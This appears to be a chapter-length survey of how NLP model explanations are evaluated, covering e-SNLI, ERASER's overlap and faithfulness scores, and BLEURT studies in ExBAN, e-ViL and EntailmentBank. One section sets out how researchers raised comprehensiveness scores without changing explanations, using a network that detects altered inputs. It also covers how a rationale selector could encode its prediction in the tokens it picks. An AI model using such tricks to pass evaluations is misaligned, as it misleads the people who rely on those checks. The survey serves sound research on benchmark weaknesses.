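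Tan doubts that more careful annotators would solve the problem. Psychologists have found that people can predict things they cannot explain. Most drivers, for example, know that turning the key starts the car, but few can say how. People also report their own reasoning inaccurately, and everyday explanations leave out most of the steps. In e-SNLI, the annotators already knew the label, so they were justifying a given answer rather than recording how they had reached one. Tan concludes that researchers should be sceptical about using human explanations as the ground truth for evaluating a machine's.

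Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, tried to measure the quality of gold explanations by whether they help a model do the task. Without explanations, the language model T5 labelled 90.7% of e-SNLI pairs correctly. When they added the gold explanations only at test time, accuracy fell to 67.6%. When they also trained the model with explanations, accuracy rose to 98.1%. Their score adds the two changes from 90.7%, −23.1 and +7.4 points, which gives e-SNLI −0.157 on a scale from −2 to 2. Both versions of CoS-E got positive scores, despite their nonsensical explanations.

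Yao and colleagues suspect that T5 had trouble with the negations that annotators often use for neutral and contradictory pairs. If so, the fall in accuracy reflects the model's weaknesses more than the annotators'. The rise is ambiguous too, because the wording of an e-SNLI explanation nearly always reveals the label, so a model trained with explanations can get the answer from them. Yao and colleagues caution that a high score does not necessarily mean people would find the explanations good.

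Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, asked people directly. For 250 examples from each of three datasets, they showed crowd workers the gold explanation next to one by GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020. Three workers chose between each pair. GPT-3 had seen a few sample explanations beforehand, either from the dataset or written by the researchers. These are the shares of the votes in percent:

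| Dataset | Samples for GPT-3 | Preferred gold | Tie | Preferred GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | From the dataset | 63.6 | 11.6 | 24.8 |
| e-SNLI | By the researchers | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |
| CoS-E | From the dataset | 20.3 | 34.9 | 44.8 |
| CoS-E | By the researchers | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |

The e-SNLI explanations did much better than those in CoS-E, whereas Yao and colleagues found the opposite order. But with good samples, GPT-3 did at least as well as the gold explanation in half of the votes on e-SNLI, and newer models would probably do better. Similarity to the gold explanation is the wrong goal whenever the system's explanation is better.

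These preferences are also a weak standard, because the workers agreed little with each other. Krippendorff's alpha on e-SNLI was 0.3 in the first comparison and 0.2 in the second, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In a separate study, Wiegreffe and colleagues had workers rate explanations on several qualities. Acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with whether the explanation contained new information (0.05).

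In one pair from the comparison, the premise describes a man with an oven mitt about to cook meat, and the hypothesis is that he is cooking something to eat. The gold explanation mentions that meat is a food and that an oven mitt suggests hot utensils. GPT-3 wrote, "Cooking is usually done to prepare food to eat." Two of the three workers preferred GPT-3's explanation, but its BLEU score is 0 because it shares no two consecutive words with the gold explanation.

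## ERASER: scoring highlighted words

HotpotQA and e-SNLI each introduced scores for one kind of task. ERASER, which DeYoung and colleagues released in 2019, applies one set of scores to rationales from seven datasets. By then, researchers had been collecting human rationales for over a decade, at first to train classifiers rather than to judge explanations.

### Where human rationales came from

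In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) wanted classifiers to learn from fewer examples. They had annotators highlight the evidence for their labels, since anyone who labels a film review as positive or negative already has to find it. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, typically highlighting eight or nine passages in each.

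They then made "contrast examples" by deleting a highlighted passage from a review, and trained the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the contrast example. This raised its accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%.

Rationales don't have to be complete to help a classifier learn. The annotation guidelines read, "You do not need to go out of your way to mark everything." Among four annotators compared, the least thorough marked 5 passages per review and the most thorough marked 11. About 91% of the least thorough annotator's passages overlapped with someone else's, but that annotator found only 40% of the passages the most thorough one marked.

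Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, used human markings to score a system instead of training it. The first part of their system selects words from a beer review, and the second predicts the reviewer's rating from those words alone. They trained both parts together to minimise

cost = (predicted rating − actual rating)² + λ₁ × (number of words selected) + λ₂ × (number of times the selection starts or stops)

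The constants λ₁ and λ₂ control how strongly the system favours short, unbroken selections.

Lei and colleagues tested the system on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect of the beer. Of the words the system selected to explain the rating for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The figures for smell and palate were 95.1% and 80.2%. They chose this task because what counts as a rationale is often ambiguous, but there is little ambiguity here. However, the markings only identify the topic of each sentence, so the word "the" counts as correct for the smell rating if it comes from a sentence about smell, whether or not it had anything to do with the rating.

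### Seven datasets under one roof

The benchmarks GLUE and SuperGLUE each combine several existing language-understanding tasks, and competition on them had driven rapid progress. DeYoung and colleagues wanted ERASER to do the same for explanations. It also reuses existing datasets, including the film reviews from 2007, FEVER and the highlighted words (but not the written explanations) from e-SNLI.

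| Dataset | Task | Average length in tokens | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Find the effect of a treatment in a report on a clinical trial | 4,761 | Not measured |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes/no question from a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Check a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Judge a proposed answer to a question about a text | 303 | 0.73 |
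| CoS-E | Answer a commonsense question | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Label the relation between two sentences | 16 | 0.74 |

Tokens are words and punctuation marks. Cohen's kappa measures how far annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

DeYoung and colleagues call the agreement high, but some of these figures overstate it. For BoolQ, Movie Reviews and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which included that annotator's own vote. The figure for FEVER comes from only 24 documents. For Evidence Inference, they hired medical professionals but assigned only one to each article, so they could not measure agreement.

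In Evidence Inference, BoolQ and Movie Reviews, the original annotators had not necessarily marked all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues paid to have all of it marked in part of the data. A medical professional took about 31 minutes to mark one clinical article, which cost 13 dollars.

The exhaustive rationales cover much more text than the originals. In the validation data for Movie Reviews, the original rationales cover 7.5% of the text and the exhaustive ones, for a sample of 50 reviews, cover 19.1%. If the original rationale lay inside the exhaustive one, a system that marked exactly the exhaustive rationale would have an F1 of only about 0.56 against the original.

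### Overlap with human rationales

ERASER's first group of scores compares a system's rationale with the human one. DeYoung and colleagues considered exact match too harsh, since one extra word spoils the match but rarely the meaning. They borrowed intersection-over-union (IOU) from computer vision, citing Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2009), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, a benchmark for detecting objects in images. For two passages, IOU is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens in either:

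IOU = shared tokens / (shared tokens + tokens in only one of the two)

ERASER counts a passage selected by the system as a match if its IOU with any gold passage is above 0.5, then calculates F1 from these matches. A second score, token F1, compares individual tokens and gives partial credit without a threshold.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels the sentence "The plot is very thin but the acting is truly superb" positive, and the gold rationale is "the acting is truly superb". The table shows scores for three possible selections.

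| Selected words | IOU | IOU F1 | Token precision | Token recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truly superb" | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| "the acting is" | 0.60 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| The whole sentence | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Both scores favour "the acting is", which omits the only words of praise. "Truly superb" gets the lowest token F1, below even highlighting the whole sentence, which explains nothing. Partial overlap makes more sense for images, where a box around 60% of a dog still shows a dog, than for sentences, where the evidence is often only one or two words.

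The two scores can also rank systems differently. DeYoung and colleagues trained the system of Lei and colleagues on Movie Reviews with and without human rationales. Adding the rationales raised IOU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124 but lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285.

For methods that give every token an importance score instead of selecting a passage, ERASER uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The scoring program adds tokens to the selection one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and calculates precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting curve is 1 if every token in the gold rationale ranks above every other token. An AUPRC is meaningful only when compared with a baseline. On CoS-E, random importance scores reached 0.594, and the best method reached only 0.606.

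### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

ERASER's second group of scores is meant to measure faithfulness. Let p(text) be the probability that the model gives to its original prediction when it receives that text. Then

comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the rationale)

sufficiency = p(full input) − p(rationale alone)

If the model relied on the rationale, removing it should make the model much less confident, so high comprehensiveness is good. The rationale alone should leave the model about as confident as before, so low sufficiency is good, despite the name. Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident after losing part of the text.

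Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for the sentence about the thin plot and superb acting, and reacts to missing words as follows:

| Rationale | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "truly superb" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| "the acting is" | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

Now "truly superb" is the better rationale on both counts, which reverses the order given by IOU and token F1.

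For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the falls in probability. To measure sufficiency, they kept only those tokens instead and averaged the falls in the same way.

Researchers developed these scores specifically for explanations, rather than borrowing them as they did F1 and BLEU, and the scores need no gold explanation. They are based on the contrast examples of Zaidan and colleagues and on two measures from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019). Unlike F1 and BLEU, they also use the model itself. The classifier described earlier calls every short review negative but still highlights "extraordinarily horrendous". If someone deletes those words, the review is still short and the classifier is just as confident, so comprehensiveness is 0, which shows that the explanation is unfaithful. The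 two words alone are also a short review, so sufficiency is 0 too, but for sufficiency that is a perfect score. This is a good reason to calculate both, since sufficiency alone would miss the problem.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment or gold labels, and comprehensiveness and sufficiency do not. But Jacovi and Goldberg place such tests among methods that assume each part of the input contributes independently. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", and either is enough for the classifier, deleting one word barely changes its output even though the classifier uses both.

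The scores depend on the model as well as the explanation. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) gives an example in which perfectly faithful explanations score better for one model than for another because the first relies on fewer parts of the input. These scores are therefore safer for comparing explanations of the same model than for comparing models.

### When the two groups of scores conflict

DeYoung and colleagues tested three common ways of giving each word an importance score. Attention weights are numbers inside a network that set how much each word contributes to its summary of the text. Gradients measure how much the output would change if a word's vector changed slightly. LIME deletes random words many times, records the model's predictions and fits a simple formula to them. These are the results for Movie Reviews:

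| Method | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Of the three methods, attention matches the human rationales most closely but has the lowest comprehensiveness, while LIME matches them least closely but has the highest. DeYoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that attention can give plausible but unfaithful explanations. LIME has an advantage on comprehensiveness because it looks for important words by deleting words, and the score is calculated in a similar way.

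*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that human rationales do not necessarily score well on the second group of metrics, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This is expected if the first group measures plausibility and the second measures faithfulness, since a model may not use the evidence that a person would. But it means that a system cannot always improve on both, so someone has to decide which matters more for a given use.

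### Inputs with missing words

To calculate comprehensiveness, a program gives the model a text with the highlighted words removed, such as "The plot is very thin but the acting is". A model trained on complete reviews has rarely processed text like this. Zaidan and colleagues warned in 2007 that deleting passages could leave ungrammatical sentences and make some language software behave strangely. They suggested replacing the words with a special placeholder instead.

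A common form of the objection is that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because the evidence was gone or because the text looked odd. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) disagree, arguing that for a given trained model the cause is clear, since removing the words changed the prediction. They object instead that the model never learned how to react to texts with words removed, so its reaction depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers it started training with, while people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data.

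Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept between 5% and 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets but changed the explanation scores considerably. On BoolQ, the comprehensiveness score of one method's explanations fell from 55.8 to 31.6 out of 100. Scores for a normally trained model can therefore depend heavily on how it handles unfamiliar text.

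The method in that example was random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. It also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, with a similar amount of computation. A method may therefore be able to score well with little more than a search for high-scoring words. On the clinical articles, the best search method found selections that made the normally trained model about 21 points more confident than the full text did. It is hard to see such a selection as just the part of the text that the model had relied on.

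*Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes another proposed repair, "soft" versions of both scores that hide part of each word's vector instead of deleting whole words. This makes the altered inputs more like real ones, but they are still not texts that a user would enter.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) showed how far someone could exploit this weakness. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

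They added a second network in front of an existing classifier. It had learned to recognise whether a text was a complete input, a rationale on its own or an input with its rationale removed, and which label the rationale belonged to. The combined system then works like this:

1. If the text is complete, it goes to the original classifier, so the prediction and the highlighted words stay the same.
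2. If the text is only a rationale, the system reports 100% confidence in the label.
3. If the rationale is missing, the system reports 0% confidence in the label.

In their example, a classifier is 70% confident that a review is positive and 40% confident after the rationale is removed, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.3. The combined system reports 0% confidence without the rationale, so the score rises to 0.7, the highest possible for that review.

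The table shows some of the measured effects on comprehensiveness. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Dataset | Source of the rationale | Original classifier | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Movie Reviews | LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| BoolQ | Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| MultiRC | LIME | 0.31 | 0.77 |
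| MultiRC | Random words | 0.10 | 0.75 |

On average, comprehensiveness rose by 0.59 on Movie Reviews and 0.63 on BoolQ. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 and 0.20, partly because the original classifiers already made high-confidence predictions from the rationale alone. The second network sometimes misclassified the type of text it received, but the F1 of the predictions stayed the same on these two datasets and fell by at most 1.5 points on the other three.

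The last two rows show the most serious problem with comprehensiveness. Randomly highlighted words, which have nothing to do with the model, scored 0.75 with the combined system, while LIME scored 0.31 with the original classifier. Anyone choosing between the two by this metric would therefore pick the random words.

Users enter complete texts, and for those the combined system makes the same predictions as before, even if it counts as a different model and its scores correctly describe how it reacts to missing words. Hsia and colleagues argue that such a system matters even if no honest researcher would build one, because a benchmark exists to make people optimise its scores, and doing so within the rules ought to produce better explanations. They conclude that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are unsuitable as benchmarks. The scores may still be useful for comparing a few explanations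 of one ordinary model, although Hase and colleagues' results are a reason for caution there too.

ERASER does not calculate these two scores for systems in which one part selects words and a second part predicts from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues regard such systems as faithful by construction, because they know which words the second part received. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such claims without testing them. The first part reads the whole text and could signal its own prediction through its selection, for example by selecting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative". A reader would then learn nothing from the explanation, even though the second part relied entirely on the selected token.

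Other researchers had designed a score, EVAL-X, to catch this trick. It uses a separate model, trained on texts with random words missing, to predict the label from the rationale. Hsia and colleagues defeated it by selecting the ten words in each review most typical of the label the classifier had already chosen. The separate model was right 83.7% of the time, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews for the selected words to pass as a genuine explanation.

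### Disagreement between attribution methods

Another way to check an explanation method is to see whether it agrees with other methods. Researchers had used this test to argue that attention weights are not explanations, because the weights ranked words differently from established methods. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) asked whether the established methods agree with one another.

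Neely and colleagues compared attention with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP. Each method ranked the tokens in 500 texts from each of five datasets by importance, and they measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's tau. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, tau was between 0.00 and 0.29 for every pair of methods except two pairs whose methods share most of their calculations. A tau of 0.29 means that two methods put about 64 of 100 pairs of tokens in the same order, where chance would give 50. Even the two versions of SHAP, which approximate the same quantity, reached at most 0.18.

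Agreement was much higher for an older, simpler network. On long film reviews, tau was between 0.56 and 0.94 for all pairs that did not include attention. The disagreement therefore depends on the model and the task, and is worst for the kind of network most later systems use.

Kendall's tau may exaggerate the problem, since it gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. In one of Neely and colleagues' examples, nearly all methods highlight the word "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. In *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022) argue for Pearson's correlation, which compares the importance scores themselves instead of their ranks. But Neely and colleagues had also tried Pearson's correlation and obtained similar results.

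They also doubt that each prediction has one ideal explanation. For instance, if two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, it is unclear which is more important. Several rankings might be faithful, in which case disagreement between methods does not show that any of them is wrong. The same doubt applies to ERASER's gold rationales, which treat one selection as correct.

Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check whether the explanations match their intuition for the particular use. That would help assess plausibility, but not faithfulness.

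### What ERASER was meant to do

DeYoung and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They offered their metrics as a starting point and not necessarily the best ones, and they said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question. They preferred "results board" to "leaderboard" because they did not want to favour any one metric. They also published the test data, which benchmark designers often keep secret, partly because they did not consider the choice of metrics settled.

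They also wrote that the quality of a rationale depends on its intended use. A doctor checking a claim about a treatment may need every relevant sentence from a clinical article, while someone sorting film reviews may need only one phrase. ERASER does not specify a use for any of its datasets, so its scores cannot reflect these differences.

The benchmark also did not test whether higher-scoring rationales help users more. People marked rationales for it, but nobody read a system's rationale and then judged it, predicted the model's output or made a decision with its help. The closest evidence that DeYoung and colleagues cite is a 2019 study by Strout and others, in which people preferred the rationales of a model that had learned from human ones. This preference gives some support to imitating human rationales, but it does not show that the rationales helped anyone do a task better.

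Despite these doubts, surveys such as *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still present comprehensiveness and sufficiency as ways to measure faithfulness, although the second also questions whether such metrics are consistent with one another.

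## ExBAN, e-ViL and EntailmentBank: checking and using BLEURT

Learned metrics such as BERTScore and BLEURT seemed an easy way to fix BLEU's trouble with paraphrases, since researchers could keep their gold explanations and change only the metric. *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations* (2022), for example, calls BLEU "too harsh" for explanations and adds BERTScore. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) justifies BERTScore by citing its closer agreement with human judgment in Zhang and colleagues' original tests, which did not involve explanations.

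A learned metric can help when explanations word the same reason differently, but not when they give different reasons. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) gives the example of a picture with the question "Is the girl happy?" and the answer "Yes". One correct explanation is that she is smiling broadly, and another is that her team has just scored. These explanations differ in meaning, so even a metric that measured similarity of meaning perfectly would give one of them a low score if the other were the gold explanation.

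### ExBAN: explanations of diagrams

Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) were the first to check BLEURT on explanations, in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*. They built ExBAN, a collection of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams where an arrow between two events shows that one affects the probability of the other. The explanations cover three diagrams. In one, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Another shows why grass gets wet, and the third shows how harvests and subsidies affect the price of a product and whether people buy it.

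Clinciu and colleagues collected human-written explanations by recruiting 85 participants through social media and asking them to describe in their own words how they understood each diagram. A different group then rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and clarity (how clear the meaning is). Of the 96 people who answered this second survey, 56 passed the checks.

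Ratings of the same explanation often varied widely. Clinciu and colleagues counted a rating of 5 or more as good and anything lower as bad. They then removed every explanation where the numbers of good and bad ratings differed by no more than one. Agreement on the remaining explanations, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was still only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity.

For each diagram, they took explanations with the highest possible rating on both scales as the gold explanations and scored the others against them. These are some of the Spearman correlations between the scores and the median ratings, for all three diagrams together:

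| Metric | Informativeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words only | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU, up to pairs of words | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| BLEU, up to runs of four | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 |

BLEURT and BERTScore did best, but not by much. If scores and ratings roughly follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.39 means that BLEURT puts about 63 of 100 pairs of explanations in the same order as the raters, compared with 50 for guessing. The human ratings of clarity and informativeness correlated at 0.82 with each other, or about 81 pairs in 100. Clarity ratings therefore predict informativeness ratings far better than any of the metrics do. This comparison favours the ratings somewhat, because the same people gave both at the same time.

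BLEURT's advantage over BLEU is also less certain than it looks in the table. For the alarm diagram, BLEURT's correlation with informativeness was 0.25, slightly below ROUGE-L's 0.29 and single-word BLEU's 0.27. No metric had a statistically significant correlation for that diagram or the one about wet grass. With this little data, the difference between 0.39 for BLEURT and 0.33 for the best version of BLEU could easily be due to chance.

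BLEURT matches human ratings better than BLEU on some explanations. People gave "The alarm is triggered by a burglary or an earthquake" 7 for both informativeness and clarity, and gave "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" 2 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. Single-word BLEU scores the second explanation higher (0.28 to 0.19), while BLEURT scores the first higher (0.52 to 0.30). But BLEURT scores "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys" even higher, at 0.56, although people found it informative (6) but unclear (2.5). Clinciu and colleagues suspect that BLEURT is more sensitive to informativeness than to clarity, but say that a larger study would have to confirm this.

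ExBAN should be a fairly easy test for any metric that compares texts, because a diagram largely determines what its description must contain. Explanations of a system's output can differ much more in content.

### Explanations of hateful tweets

Huang, Kwak and An (2022), in *Chain of Explanation*, repeated the comparison with explanations from a language model asked to spell out the hateful message that a tweet only implies. They first hired raters on Mechanical Turk, who hardly agreed with one another (alpha 0.14), and then had three experienced research assistants rate 100 explanations. Removing contested explanations by ExBAN's rule left 68, with an alpha of 0.35.

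BLEURT's correlation was 0.50 with informativeness and 0.41 with clarity, the highest of eleven metrics. BERTScore reached 0.34 and 0.26, and single-word BLEU 0.31 and 0.15. BLEURT's result is its best among the studies of whole explanations described here, but the 0.50 is uncertain by at least 0.15 in either direction because it is based on at most 68 explanations.

Removing contested explanations probably makes the metrics look better, in this study and in ExBAN. A developer who uses BLEURT on new output has no ratings, so they cannot remove the explanations people would disagree about. In the hate-speech study, such explanations were about a third of the sample.

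In the same study, telling the model which group a tweet targets, along with some other prompting, raised single-word BLEU from 43.2 to 61.8 and BLEURT from 46.3 to 54.9. Most of the gain came from naming the group, which annotators had recorded in the dataset, so the model may simply have repeated a word that the gold explanation also contains. Huang and colleagues report human ratings only for the gold explanations and their best system, so the ratings do not show whether people preferred the explanations written with the added prompting to those written without it.

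### e-ViL: explanations of answers about pictures

Kayser and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their benchmark, e-ViL, covers systems that answer a question about a picture and explain the answer in writing. It combines three datasets:

- VQA-X has questions about everyday photographs, such as what sport someone is playing.
- e-SNLI-VE, which they created, replaces the first sentence of each e-SNLI pair with the photograph it describes.
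- VCR has questions about film scenes that require common sense, such as what a character would do if someone gave him a bottle of wine.

e-ViL tested four systems on each dataset and drew 300 explanations per system and dataset, all from questions the system had answered correctly. Three crowd workers rated each explanation. Each worker first answered the question about the picture, and a wrong answer disqualified their rating. The worker then saw the system's explanation and the gold explanation, without knowing which was which, and answered this question about each: "Given the image and the question/hypothesis, does the explanation justify the answer?"

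The possible responses were "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no", worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. An explanation's score is the average of its ratings, so two votes of "yes" and one of "weak no" give (1 + 1 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.78. The system's explanation score is the average over its explanations, multiplied by 100 in the published results.

After losing 34 explanations because all three workers got the question wrong, Kayser and colleagues had ratings for 3,566. They compared these with ten metrics, including the following:

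| Metric | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.238 | 0.399 | 0.131 | 0.050 |
| BLEU, up to runs of four | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

The metric with the best overall correlation, 0.293, would order about 60 in 100 pairs of explanations as people do. BLEURT came first on e-SNLI-VE but last of ten metrics on VQA-X. METEOR, which had the lowest correlation with informativeness in ExBAN, did about as well as BERTScore in e-ViL. The two studies therefore give no reason to expect the metric that does best on one kind of explanation to do best on another.

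The differences between datasets are larger than those between metrics. Many VQA-X explanations are obvious from the answer. For example, a woman is surfing because she is riding a wave on a surfboard. VCR's explanations of film scenes are more speculative, and Kayser and colleagues suggest that the metrics do worse on them because there are more ways to explain the same thing. This is consistent with learned metrics being able to match a reworded reason to the reference explanation, but not a different reason.

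The metrics can also mislead when researchers compare whole systems. On e-SNLI-VE, the system RVT scored 4.1 points higher than PJ-X on METEOR and 2.0 higher on BERTScore, but people rated their explanations almost the same, at 59.4 and 59.6. The best system, e-UG, scored only 0.8 points higher than RVT on METEOR and 0.6 higher on BERTScore, but people rated it 9.5 points higher. A language model that never received the picture scored within 0.1 points of RVT on both metrics.

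Researchers have since used these metrics in place of human ratings. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) reports METEOR and BERTScore instead of e-ViL's human explanation score because they correlated best with human ratings in the original study. It acknowledges that such metrics reveal little about small differences between systems. The e-SNLI-VE results suggest that fairly large differences can also be misleading.

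### Multiplying answers by explanations

e-ViL also gives each system an overall score:

overall score = task score × explanation score

The task score is usually the share of questions answered correctly. Because the explanation score covers only correctly answered questions, the product equals the average score of all explanations if every explanation of a wrong answer counts as 0. Kayser and colleagues chose it so that a system could not come first by explaining a few answers well and getting the rest wrong. These are the results for VQA-X, in percent:

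| System | Task score | Explanation score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJ-X | 76.4 | 65.4 | 49.9 |
| FME | 75.5 | 63.2 | 47.7 |
| RVT | 68.6 | 67.1 | 46.0 |
| e-UG | 80.5 | 71.5 | 57.6 |

RVT has the second-best explanations but the lowest overall score, because it answers fewer questions correctly. Someone who reads only the last column would conclude that its explanations are the worst. Multiplying the two scores can also give very different systems the same result. A system that is right 90% of the time with an explanation score of 50 gets 45, and so does one that is right 50% of the time with an explanation score of 90. Users of the second system would need much more help spotting wrong answers.

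The overall score doesn't measure whether explanations help users spot wrong answers, because it counts every explanation of a wrong answer as 0. An explanation that says people are surfing because they are holding tennis rackets would alert a user to the mistake, while a convincing explanation of the same answer would hide it. HotpotQA's joint F1 has the same weakness. Kayser and colleagues adopted their treatment of wrong answers from earlier work and call it a simplification.

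Each system's explanations are scored only on the questions it answered correctly, so different systems are scored on different questions. A weak system may be rated mostly on easy questions, which are probably also easier to explain. Kayser and colleagues considered using only questions that all systems had answered correctly, but this would have biased the set towards questions the weakest system could answer and made it harder to add new systems later.

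### Large differences in scores, small differences in ratings

ExBAN's results led Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, to ask whether BLEURT could replace a user study. They built several systems for e-SNLI that draw on outside sources of common-sense knowledge and compared them with existing ones. Crowd workers judged the output of seven systems, and the gold labels and explanations, for 100 sentence pairs. Five workers per item said whether the label was correct, whether the explanation was correct and grammatical, and whether it included the common-sense knowledge needed.

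The automatic scores of the seven systems differed widely. The lowest-scoring system had a BLEU of 18.84 and a BLEURT of −0.822, and the highest-scoring, WT5-11B, had 29.01 and −0.511. (BLEURT scores can be negative, and only the differences between them matter here.) But people did not rate WT5-11B significantly better than the lowest-scoring system on any of the four questions. Their ratings of the gold explanations did not differ significantly from their ratings of any system's explanations either, and the gold explanations ranked in the lower half on all four questions.

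This may be because a contradiction can be explained in more than one way. In the first sentence of one pair, a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by. In the second, he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. One system wrote, "Happy people are not angry people." WT5-11B wrote that the man cannot play the accordion and perform a mime act at once. Either reason is enough for a contradiction, and a reader may accept both, whether or not they resemble the gold explanation.

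Schuff and colleagues' results do not show that the scores are unrelated to quality, although they call the gap between scores and ratings alarming. They compared eight sets of explanations and corrected their tests for the 28 possible pairs, so they could have missed moderate differences. They found two significant differences in explanation correctness, and both agree with the metrics, since people rated a system with a BLEU of 27.09 above two with less than 20. The study does show that a lead of ten BLEU points, or 0.3 points of BLEURT, does not guarantee that people will notice an improvement.

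### EntailmentBank: a threshold for correct conclusions

These studies used BLEURT to score whole explanations, but Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) used it more narrowly in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*. They created EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 school science questions with gold explanations in the form of trees. The leaves of a tree are known facts, and each step combines two or more statements into a new one until the last step reaches the answer. For example, the facts that a mirror is a kind of reflective object and that reflective objects reflect light lead to the intermediate conclusion that a mirror reflects light. Three trained annotators built the trees, taking about 20 minutes per question.

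A scoring program compares a system's tree with the gold tree as follows:

1. It matches each intermediate conclusion in the system's tree with one in the gold tree. To do so, it collects the leaf facts below each conclusion and chooses the gold conclusion with the highest Jaccard similarity, which is ERASER's IOU calculated over facts instead of words.
2. It calculates F1 for the leaf facts.
3. It counts a step as correct only if its inputs are exactly those of the matching gold step, and calculates F1 for the steps.
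4. It counts an intermediate conclusion as correct if its BLEURT score against the matching gold conclusion is above 0.28, and calculates F1 for the conclusions.
5. It counts the whole tree as correct only if all three F1 scores are 1.

Suppose a system draws a conclusion from facts 1 and 2. The gold tree has one conclusion based on facts 1, 2 and 3, and another based on facts 3 and 4. The system's conclusion has a similarity of 2/3 with the first (two shared facts out of three) and 0 with the second, so the program matches it with the first. The program then uses BLEURT to check whether the two sentences are close enough in meaning.

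Dalvi and colleagues labelled 300 pairs of sentences by hand to set the threshold. They chose 0.28 using some of the pairs, and it achieved an F1 of 89% on the rest. BLEURT's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the human labels across all 300 pairs. They also report that BLEURT accepted 88% of the correct conclusions and rejected 80% of the incorrect ones.

This result is much better than those in ExBAN and e-ViL, probably because the task is closer to what BLEURT was trained to do. The matched conclusions usually rest on similar facts, so the main question is whether they state the same thing. Errors still add up over a tree. If each correct conclusion has an 88% chance of passing and the errors are independent, a tree with three correct intermediate conclusions passes only 0.88³ = 68% of the time. One in five incorrect conclusions also passes.

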